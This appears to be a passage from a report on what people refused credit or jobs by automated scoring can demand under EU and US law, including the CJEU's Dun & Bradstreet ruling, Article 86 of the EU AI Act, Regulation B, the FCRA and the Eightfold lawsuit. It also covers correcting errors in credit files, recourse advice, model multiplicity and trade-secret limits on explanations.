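In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. She needs this information to contest the decision.

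The Court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet it, because neither would be short and clear enough. A company also can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

That is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. In the invented example, the agency could tell the woman that she would have passed with an address worth at least 35 points, and name some districts that qualify. This is poor advice, since she is unlikely to move house to get a phone contract, but it would give her a specific ground for objecting.

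The ruling fits the second of the three views on accountability better than the first. Companies may use black boxes if they can explain them, and a company with a readable scorecard must still explain it in words. But the phrase "actually applied" may conflict with some post hoc explanations. For example, a lender that reported LIME's simple sum would be describing a procedure it had not applied. The Court did not discuss such methods, so nobody knows yet how close an approximation has to be. A counterfactual is safer because the lender can rerun the model with the changed data and check that the decision changes as claimed.

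The Court also left open how many changes a company must report. The man who scored 500 on the invented scorecard could have passed either by paying down his cards or by waiting for his record to improve. A lender that told him only about the cards would have explained how different data would have changed the result, but he might have preferred to know that he could wait.

CK's right to see her data is separate from her right to an explanation. She can demand a copy of the profile the phone company relied on, because a profile an agency generates about someone is also that person's data. If that profile differs from the one she received, the agency must explain why, since a clear account of the wrong profile would not help her.

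The Court left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive, including how much the agency may withhold as a trade secret. It did not rule on each item in the expert's list. According to the Court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such rulings also bind other national courts facing a similar issue. The ruling therefore matters to lenders elsewhere in the EU as well.

### Who can use Article 86

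Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. The European Parliament inserted it late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's draft nor the governments' version contained a similar right. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if three conditions are met. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

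The AI Act's right to an explanation covers more decisions than the GDPR, because it can apply even when a human made the final choice. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, refers to decisions based mainly on a system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article more broadly, as covering any use of a high-risk system that could by its nature substantially influence the result. They argue that the new right would otherwise add little to the GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling.

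Wendehorst and Dorffner also discuss a possible loophole in the right to an explanation. The Act's high-risk category leaves out narrow or preparatory tasks, so an employer might avoid explaining its decision just by claiming that it had used its ranking software only for such a task. They conclude that a system can fall outside the category when its provider supplies it for such a task, but that the deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid the duty to explain by describing its own use as minor.

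A good answer to the warehouse applicant might be: "Software ranked all 200 applications and our recruiter read the first five. It ranked you 140th mainly because it found no experience with stock-planning software." He would learn that no human had read his application, which he would not learn from an explanation of the scoring alone. But Article 86 doesn't expressly require the employer to say what would have changed the result.

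Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the roof loan would probably come under the GDPR. SCHUFA puts the duty to explain on the agency that calculated the score, while Article 86 puts it on the bank or employer, which may know little about a vendor's model.

### When Article 86 takes effect

The start date for Article 86 is less clear than that for the Act's other high-risk duties. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus". According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties because they did not expect the technical standards to be ready in time.

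The new Article 113, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for credit and recruitment systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) likewise shows that the Omnibus kept the general date except for provisions with their own dates. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026.

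A bank could object that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and that Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed part of the law. On this argument, no credit or hiring system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can demand an explanation until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit and hiring. The reason for the delay also doesn't fit Article 86 well, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell someone why it rejected him. The date in the text for Article 86 seems more likely to be right, but the bank's argument is serious enough that a court may have to settle it.

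If the right already applies, people will find it hard to use because two related duties have been postponed. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved, and Article 13 will require providers to give deployers information that helps them interpret its outputs. Until those duties apply, the warehouse applicant may have a right to an explanation, but the Act doesn't require the employer to tell him that software ranked him, or any vendor that sold the software to help explain it.

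Older systems may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions a grace period under Article 111(2), which broadly covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that kept an old model unchanged might therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, though it would still have to answer requests under the GDPR.

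### Other changes to European rules

The EU's revised consumer credit directive, Directive 2023/2225, also gives borrowers rights that have no equivalent for job candidates. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply even when a computer doesn't decide alone, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal.

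In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The rule currently allows a company to make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, among other grounds. The proposal would clarify that an automated decision can count as necessary even if a human could have made it. A lender could then automate refusals with less legal risk, but applicants could still ask for a human to review their case.

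Another part of the same proposal, which may matter more to people like CK, would let companies refuse a request for access if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who wanted an explanation in order to sue for discrimination might first have to argue about her motives. The AI Omnibus did not include these changes, and usd expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027.

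### Principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, and their duty doesn't depend on whether a computer was involved. Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either include its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones. A lender can't simply tell her that she failed to reach its pass mark or meet its internal standards.

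The regulation's official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system must choose the reasons from the facts the system scored, even if the applicant will not see how a fact relates to repaying a loan. The lender still has some choice about which facts to put first, as the previous section described.

However, the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a fact counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender could therefore lawfully send the phrase "length of credit history" to the applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, whose 24-year history had counted against him because it was long. A statement of how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested for CK, would have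 shown him whether a longer or shorter history would have helped.

The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to complex models. In 2022, it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't identify specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest phrase on the regulation's sample form when that phrase wasn't the real reason. It added that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut someone's credit because of the kinds of shops she used.

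The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 but left Regulation B in place. The regulation still contains no exception for complex models, and its appendix on sample forms still bars lenders from ticking the closest reason when the true one isn't listed. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's public view of how specific a reason has to be when a model uses unusual data. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and an applicant who disagreed could no longer cite a current CFPB statement.

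The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score to tell her the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers. The lender must also name the agency that supplied her file, so that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The factors behind the score may differ from the reasons for the refusal. For example, her score might be low mainly because of late payments, while the lender refused her because her income was too low for the loan.

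### Whether a match score is a consumer report

No general federal law requires American employers to tell rejected candidates why they failed. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when an employer uses a "consumer report", such as a background check. The employer must tell the candidate about the report in advance and get her consent. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer must then wait a reasonable time before rejecting her, and send a second notice if it does.

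*Kistler v. Eightfold* tests whether these rules cover the scores that hiring software produces. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the vendor Eightfold AI in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case is now in federal court. The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* (2026) alleges that Eightfold secretly collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the data include social media profiles, and that Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

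According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the law defines a consumer report as a communication of information about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that someone uses or expects to use in deciding whether that person is eligible for a job. A "likelihood of success" score based on guesses about attitudes and abilities seems to fit this part of the definition easily.

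It is harder to decide whether Eightfold is the kind of company the statute covers. Only a "consumer reporting agency" can produce a consumer report, which the FCRA defines as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold denies that it is one. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises its July 2026 brief, in which Eightfold calls itself a software company that neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. The National Law Review quotes the company's earlier statement that its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates".

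The plaintiffs' case is much stronger if they can show that Eightfold added information from elsewhere. If Eightfold only compared each résumé with the job description, it can argue that it just supplied a tool for employers to read the applications they received. The plaintiffs could still reply that the definition of a reporting agency covers companies that "evaluate" information as well as those that assemble it. But a court may be reluctant to accept that reading, because it might turn many software vendors into reporting agencies. Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026, and the two sides were still arguing about the motion in July.

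In a 2024 circular, the CFPB supported the candidates' position in general terms, warning that the FCRA can cover background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers obtain from other companies. The bureau rescinded this circular in May 2025 too, as FindLaw notes in its account of the lawsuit, so the court will have to read the statute without current guidance from the regulator.

A victory would give candidates a chance to correct mistakes, which is different from a right to reasons. If the warehouse applicant scored 2 out of 5 because the vendor had matched him with somebody else's online profile, a copy of the report before the decision would let him point this out while the job was still open. If the profile was his own, he might see the score and the data without learning how one led to the other. The FCRA also lets agencies leave "risk scores" and other predictors out of the files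 they show people on request, so he would need the employer's copy to see the score.

Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* contrasts Kistler's case with *Mobley v. Workday*. Mobley must show that the software harmed a protected group. Kistler's claim is about process and transparency, so she doesn't need statistics on thousands of applicants and could win even if the scores were accurate and fair. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 100,000 candidates could claim between $10 million and $100 million.

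### Colorado and California

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require deployers to explain an adverse decision within 30 days. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that it replaces an earlier Act that would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems every year. The new law drops these requirements and concentrates on notices and disclosure. Colorado has moved from the third view of accountability towards the second, as the CFPB did when it removed the effects test from its credit rules.

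Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged Colorado's earlier Act in court. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it until at least 14 days after the court rules on a request to block it. Lawmakers have since replaced that Act with a lighter one, so the challengers would have to show that their objections also apply to the new law. State officials filed draft rules for the new law on 11 August 2026, and the final rules could affect how detailed an explanation must be.

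California has two sets of rules that are easy to confuse. The first, from its Civil Rights Council, took effect in October 2025. It clarifies that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems, and it requires employers to keep the data from those systems for four years. A candidate who sues may be able to obtain these records, but the rules don't require the employer to explain its decision to her before she sues.

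Companies must comply with the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. A company must tell people before it uses an automated system for an important decision about them. If someone asks, the company must explain the system's logic and how it used the output in that person's case. The rules apply only if the system replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. An employer can avoid them if a person who understands the output also considers other information and has the authority to decide differently.

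The California privacy rules do little for borrowers, because the law behind them exempts most data that banks collect under federal financial law. It also exempts smaller employers unless they trade in personal data on a large scale.

### What each person can demand

| Place | Refused borrower | Rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the GDPR | Her data, and an explanation of a score that largely decided the refusal | His data, and an explanation if software in effect made the decision |
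| EU, under Article 86 (date open to dispute) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, where no other EU right covers them | The same, even if a recruiter made the final choice |
| United States, federal law | The principal reasons, any credit score the lender used, and a copy of her credit file | No reasons; a copy of any consumer report before the employer rejects him because of it |
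| Colorado, from January 2027 | An explanation within 30 days where the state law covers the loan, as well as the federal notice | An explanation within 30 days |
| California, from January 2027 | Usually only what federal law provides | The system's logic and its role in his case, if it replaced human judgement |

An American lender must tell a borrower, without being asked, either the reasons for its decision or that she can request them. A European usually has to know her rights and make a request, and CK's dispute was still in court more than five years after she won a final ruling. But a European who persists may get a much fuller answer. She can ask how the system used her data and obtain the profile behind the decision. The American may receive four short phrases from which she can't tell whether a figure was too high or too low.

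A candidate's right to an explanation often depends on how the employer arranged its hiring process. Suppose three employers use the same ranking software. The first rejects everyone below a cut-off, the second has a recruiter glance at each résumé, and the third has a recruiter read each one carefully before looking at the score. Under the GDPR and California's privacy rules, only the first clearly owes an explanation of the software. The second may claim that a human decided, and the candidate cannot easily find out how long the recruiter spent on the résumé. Article 86 of the EU AI Act should cover the first two, since the software could strongly influence both decisions, and it may also cover the third.

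No right in the table lets an applicant demand the system's refusal rates by sex or age.

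## What a refused person can learn and do

Suppose the man who scored 500 points gets every document the law entitles him to. He is well placed to check the facts in his file because he knows which accounts are his and when he paid. Advice on how to pass is less dependable, and he cannot learn from any letter about his own case whether the lender chose a good model or treats people fairly.

### Whether the facts were right

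The best evidence on errors in credit files comes from an old study, published by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012. In it, 1,001 randomly selected people reviewed their files from the three national credit agencies with a trained helper. Those who found a possible error could dispute it, and the researchers then obtained new files and scores. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results.

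| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one file changed | 206 | 21% |
| Got a different score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk band | 52 | 5% |

A better band can mean a cheaper car loan. The agencies held files on about 200 million people, so 5% of them would be about 10 million. But four out of five people who found an error stayed in the same band, and more than half of the changed scores moved by fewer than 20 points. The agencies also decided the disputes themselves, and they may have deleted some true entries that nobody confirmed and kept some false ones.

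Newer figures vary widely. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) found that 44% of volunteers who obtained their files saw at least one error, and 27% saw an error about a debt. Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* (2024) notes that the more than 4,000 participants did not represent the country. Some may have volunteered because they suspected a mistake, and an out-of-date address counted as an error. In a representative survey in 2023, 11% of Americans who had ever checked their credit report said they had spotted an error. The FTC's participants had help, which may be why they found more. There seems to be no comparable study of the facts that hiring software extracts from CVs.

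Even if the man finds an error, he still doesn't know whether it was the reason he was refused the loan. If the missed payment was somebody else's, for example, deleting it would still leave him 20 points short. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes giving refused people "what-if" access, letting them rerun the model with a limited number of changes to their files. He could then see whether the correction would be enough before spending weeks on a dispute.

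### Getting an error corrected

An American credit agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. It asks the company that supplied the entry, and the company may simply repeat it. Consumer Reports describes the case of a person named Milgram, whose employee opened a credit card in Milgram's name and ran up tens of thousands of dollars of debt. The employee was convicted of identity theft, but JPMorgan Chase still held Milgram responsible because payments for the card had come from Milgram's bank accounts, even though the employee had made those payments illegally. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the bank's investigation had been reasonable.

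Many people give up after a failed dispute. The FTC later interviewed 121 participants who had failed to get at least one disputed entry changed. By then, 37 accepted that the entry was right. The other 84 still thought something in their files was wrong, but half of them planned to drop the matter, mostly because it seemed unimportant or they had no time. Corrections usually lasted. A year later, a deleted entry had reappeared for only two of 202 people.

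The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit and similar reports in 2025. Companies said they had corrected something or given other non-monetary relief in 40% of the cases they received, and closed 51% with only an explanation. The 40% figure doesn't measure how often genuine errors are corrected, because one person can complain about several companies at once, and credit-repair firms and AI agents now file complaints. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026), the bureau also blames the surge on businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise people's scores. It has changed its website to remind people to go to the credit agency first.

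In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people who complained said they had already tried to fix the problem. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was about as high as the consumers' own. The agencies evidently record disputes differently. By mid-2025 all three took more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint, so a loan offer could expire before the borrower got a correction.

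Regulators don't seem to publish similar figures on requests for explanations, so it is unclear how many refused borrowers in Europe use their right to an explanation, or how many of those borrowers later get the loan.

### What would change the result

Advice on how to pass is harder to rely on than a list of facts. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a refusal letter names entries in a file, which an applicant can change only through actions, and one action may change several entries.

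Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and ten for each year in the current job, and requires 65 points. A woman who earns $30,000 and has worked in her job for three years scores 60. The lender truthfully tells her that another $5,000 of income would be enough. She moves to a job that pays $38,000, and her score drops to 38 because her years in the job start again from zero. If she had stayed, she would have passed after six months without a raise. The lender should also have told her that the extra $5,000 would be enough only if she kept her current job.

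The lender also has to guess which change would be easiest for her. The usual distance measures are based on other people's data rather than her effort, so two lenders with different data could give her different advice. She might have good reasons to ignore the advice, such as a new job with better health insurance. A lender that knew about her health, family and plans could advise her better, but Barocas and colleagues object that collecting this information would invade the privacy of the people it was meant to help.

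Many lenders decide on an interest rate as well as whether to lend. A letter may describe how to get a loan at 25% when the applicant would accept only one at 10%, and getting the 10% loan might require quite different changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that the lender can choose which loan to describe and may pick the one that earns it the most. They suggest requiring lenders to disclose how they produce explanations, and perhaps also to act in the applicant's interest when giving them.

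### When the model changes

A borrower may need a year to follow the advice, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) measured how much such advice depends on the model, using data on German loan applicants and 24 linear models built to differ while predicting about equally well. He limited each refused applicant's total change to the equivalent of two standard deviations in one fact, or about 1.4 in each of two.

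| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Some affordable change satisfies a given model (average) | 92.5% |
| Every model has an affordable change that satisfies it | 64.4% |
| One affordable change satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |

For about a third of applicants, at least one of the 24 models left no feasible way to pass. Another 7% could pass each model with a feasible change, but no single change worked for all 24. When the limit was five standard deviations, 99.7% of applicants had a single change that satisfied every model, but few people could change their finances that much. These models may also differ more than a lender's old and new versions usually do, so the figures don't show how often a real lender's advice stops working after a model update.

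Advice can also stop working if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* describes how the pool of applicants then changes, and a lender that refits its model may change which applicants it accepts. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have low card balances and 50 of them, or 5%, default. The lender advises refused applicants to pay down their cards, and 500 do so by borrowing elsewhere, which leaves their finances no better than before. Of these, 100 default. The default rate for people with low balances is now 150 in 1,500, or 10%. A lender that accepts only applicants with a default risk below 8% would start refusing people who had followed its advice.

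Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat such advice as a promise, so that anyone who makes the changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect the borrower, but the lender would bear the risk that *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes. A time limit on the promise, such as six months, would divide the risk between them.

### Grounds for overturning a refusal

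Some applicants don't want to change anything, because they think the lender is wrong about them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods do little to help these people contest the decision. Suppose a letter shows that the lender would have accepted an almost identical applicant. If the two deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the acceptance. Sometimes different answers are justified, as when one applicant is 17 and the other 18.

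They think three kinds of evidence are strong enough, by the lender's own standards, to reverse a decision. The first is a wrong entry whose correction would change the result. The second is a relevant fact that the model didn't take into account. A borrower could show a signed contract for a better job, much as a student flagged for cheating by software can show earlier drafts of her essay. The third is proof that equally good models give different results for the applicant, which she can't get without the lender's help.

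A new fact can change a decision only if somebody has the authority to consider it. If the lender's staff are not allowed to overrule the score, a borrower who sends the contract can still get the same answer.

### What one notice cannot show

A notice about one person can't reveal discrimination, because detecting it requires comparing that person with others, as a bias audit does. Barocas and colleagues note that advice about the easiest change can even conceal how much a decision depended on something the person cannot change, such as race.

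A notice also doesn't show whether the facts it lists cause people to default. People who are short of money may take out store cards, so a store card can predict default without causing it. Closing the card might raise an applicant's score but leave her just as short of money, and she could end up with a loan she can't repay. To learn whether a change makes borrowers less likely to default, a lender would have to study people who made that change.

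The lender also can't learn from a score what one person will do. The woman with the leaking roof has an estimated risk of 40%, which means about 40 in 100 people with files like hers default. If the bank refuses all 100, it turns away about 60 who would have repaid, and it can't tell which ones. Her estimate also depends on what the bank records. If the bank added her twenty years of working for the city, it would compare her with a different group and might get 15%. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore distinguish a decision that is right given the recorded facts from one that is right about the person.

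The lender chose its pass mark before she applied. If it cares only about profit, it should lend when:

chance of default < profit on a repaid loan ÷ (profit on a repaid loan + loss on a default)

If a lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, the limit is a default risk of 500 / 5,500, or 9.1%. If a repaid loan earned $1,000, the limit would be 16.7%. An applicant with a 12% risk would be refused under the first limit and approved under the second, although nothing about her is different. Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice of how many mistakes to accept an ethical one, and the lender can't justify that choice by listing her missed payments.

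Somebody also chose what the model should predict, and even a full points table doesn't show that choice. A model like the Mexican employers', which predicts who will stay for 90 days, could reject an excellent worker who seemed likely to leave sooner.

### When an equally good model would have said yes

Suppose a bank has two models that each judge 90 of 100 past borrowers correctly, but make different mistakes. The first refuses a new applicant and the second accepts her. If the bank uses the first, it can't justify the refusal by saying it chose the more accurate model. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that this weakens the justification for any refusal that another equally accurate model would reverse. The developers may have unknowingly decided her case by choosing a random starting number.

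One reply, attributed to the legal scholar Pauline Kim, is that nobody is entitled to the particular model that favours them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a serious problem mainly when the same system excludes a person everywhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likewise suggests that some arbitrariness may be acceptable in hiring, since candidates usually apply to several employers. This is a good reply if employers use different systems, but not if most buy the same one.

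There is little evidence on how often equally good credit models reach opposite decisions. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, switching boosting programs reversed about a fifth of narrow passes. It would have reversed a smaller share of all decisions, because most applicants are further from the pass mark. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a finding that risk scores varied by more than 10% for at least 82% of cases in three data sets, but a score can vary that much without crossing a pass mark.

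The best-known figures come from criminal justice. On the COMPAS data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17% of people. For 44%, at least one competing model gave a different prediction, but this is a worst-case figure because a single differing model is enough to count a person. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst cases suggest, because many different models still give the same prediction for most people.

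Freiesleben and colleagues would have lenders report how much equally good models disagree about each applicant. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, but 30 of 100 equally good models would accept her. If the recorded facts justify acceptance, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they justify refusal, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That doesn't give her refusal a 30% chance of being wrong, because if the facts justify refusal, the bank reached the right answer. But the split would show that her case was close, which is a good reason to have a person review it.

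Multiplicity can also help applicants. As Black and colleagues point out, a lender with several equally accurate models can choose one that relies on facts people can change.

### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Readable models don't always help people notice mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

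Those participants were using a model's advice, as a loan officer does. Participants in several recent credit experiments have the same role. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants approve or refuse other people's loan requests with the help of similar cases, Shapley shares, rules or counterfactuals. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judge each application on their own, then again after seeing the AI's advice. Such experiments can test whether explanations improve a lender's decisions, but not whether a refused borrower can use them.

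Other studies put people closer to the applicant's position but focus on their opinions. Participants in *Trust in Transparency* (2025) submit ten simulated loan applications and receive different kinds of explanation, or none. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) examines how lay people judge explanations in invented cases, such as that of a retired woman refused a bank loan to renovate her home. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), people read 32 pairs of messages from a bank and pick the more useful one in each pair. A semi-factual describes a change that would make no difference, such as "even without the missed payment, you would not have passed". This could save the man with 500 points from waiting for no benefit, but a preference for such a message doesn't prove that people act on it successfully.

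*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made decisions seem fairer, whether a person or a computer had decided. This is welcome when the decision is fair, but a polite and plausible letter may also discourage someone from challenging an unfair one.

A more direct test would give participants a refusal based on a file with one planted error, send them different letters, and count how many found the error and got the decision reversed. In 2019 Barocas and colleagues called for research on what people do after receiving an explanation, and there still seems to be little of it.

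### Two notices

The lender could send the man with 500 points this poor notice:

> We cannot offer you a loan. The main reasons are the balances on your card accounts, your payment record, and the length of your credit history. Agency A supplied your credit file, and you may ask it for a free copy.

Everything in it is true. But he can't tell which payment the lender means, whether his history is too short or too long, or whether paying down his cards would be enough. A good notice could use the same scorecard and add some invented details from his file:

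> We refused your loan application on 3 December 2026 because a computer gave you 500 points and you need 560. Everyone starts with 600, and we used only three facts, all from Agency A. First, you owe $9,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000, and we subtract 60 points for balances above 80% of the limit. Second, you missed a payment on your store card in March 2026, and we subtract 40 points for a missed payment in the past year. Third, your credit history is four years and two months long, and you would gain 30 points if it were longer than five years. If you reduce your card balances to $8,000 or less and the other facts stay the same, you will have 560 points. We will then give you the loan if you apply again by 3 June 2027, even if we have changed our scoring. If your balances stay high, removing the missed payment will not be enough. You would also need a history of more than five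 years, which you will have from November 2027. If any of these facts are wrong, you can send us evidence and we will recalculate your score. You can also tell us about anything the score leaves out, and a loan officer who can overrule it will read your reply.

A lender with a black-box model could test the changes on it and then offer the same promise and review, but it couldn't fit the whole calculation into a letter. Even the good notice leaves some questions for other people to answer.

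| What the good notice leaves out | Who could find out |
|---|---|
| Whether the lender refuses some groups more often | A regulator or auditor with the results for all applicants |
| Whether paying down cards makes people more likely to repay | Researchers who follow borrowers after they pay down their cards |
| Whether this man would have repaid | Nobody, unless a lender gives him the loan |
| Why the pass mark is 560, and what the score predicts | The managers who approved the scorecard |
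| Whether an equally accurate scorecard would have accepted him | The lender's analysts, by running his file through the alternatives |

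## What deployers may have grounds to withhold

The good notice in the last section gives the applicant every number in the scorecard. Few lenders would send it, even with nothing to hide, because a rival could use the formula and applicants could give false information to pass. Someone could also reconstruct a more complex model from many such notices. To prove that it treated everyone alike, the lender might have to show one customer the files of others.

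### Trade secrets

A lender earns money by ranking borrowers better than its competitors do. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, one extra point of AUC was worth $82,500. If a competitor could read the lender's formula in a rejection letter, it would get the same gain without paying for the analysts, and the lender would have less reason to improve its model.

EU law protects a trade secret on three conditions, which the Court of Justice quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. People in the trade must not generally know the information or be able to get it easily, it must be worth money because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The exact number of points a lender deducts for one missed payment, say 40, might qualify, but the fact that missed payments lower a score hardly could, because every lender knows it.

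German courts used to protect much more than that. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's formula, its weights and its method of forming comparison groups as trade secrets that took priority over people's interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025). The supervisory authority and outside experts could examine the method, but the people being scored could not. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a company's secrets.

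In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that EU law rules out a blanket exemption like Austria's. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs both sides' interests in the particular case and decides how much the person receives. It may hold back part of the material, but the company's interests can't justify refusing the person all information. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) lists summaries, redactions and anonymised data as possible compromises.

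In the invented example about CK, an authority could look at the agency's whole points table and let her learn that her address earned 20 points and that she needed 35, while keeping the points for every other district secret. She could then challenge the use of her address, but a competitor who saw her letter could not rebuild the table.

The procedure has two weaknesses. First, the Vienna court asked what minimum information a person must receive when the authority sees more than she does, and the Court of Justice gave no list. Second, a company loses little by claiming secrecy, because doing so postpones the explanation while someone else examines the claim. If that takes until next year, the explanation will be of little use to a person who needs a phone contract this month.

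### Gaming

Lenders also worry that people who know the rule will change their data to suit it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a rule. Contestant learns about the rule and may change his data, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data, and Contestant wants a favourable result without too high a cost.

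Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 560. Applicants can raise their scores without changing their real finances, at a cost of €10 a point. The loan is worth €300 to each applicant, so nobody will add more than 30 points. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 560, people with true scores from 530 to 559 also get loans. If it publishes 590, everyone with a true score of 560 or more can still reach the mark, but for anyone else doing so would cost more than the loan is worth.

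The lender's decisions are correct again, but applicants with true scores from 560 to 589 have to spend up to €300 on changes that benefit nobody. The outcome is worse if the cost varies between applicants. A woman with a true score of 570 who has to pay €30 a point can add only 10 points, so the lender refuses her although she would repay.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, a computer can efficiently find a rule whose error is almost as low as possible. However, the lender has to know what changes cost the applicant, and the researchers treat every change as manipulation. Real applicants can also improve. A man who pays off his credit cards from his wages becomes a safer borrower, unlike one who only moves the debt elsewhere. Similarly, a job candidate can take a course in stock-planning software or simply list the software on his CV.

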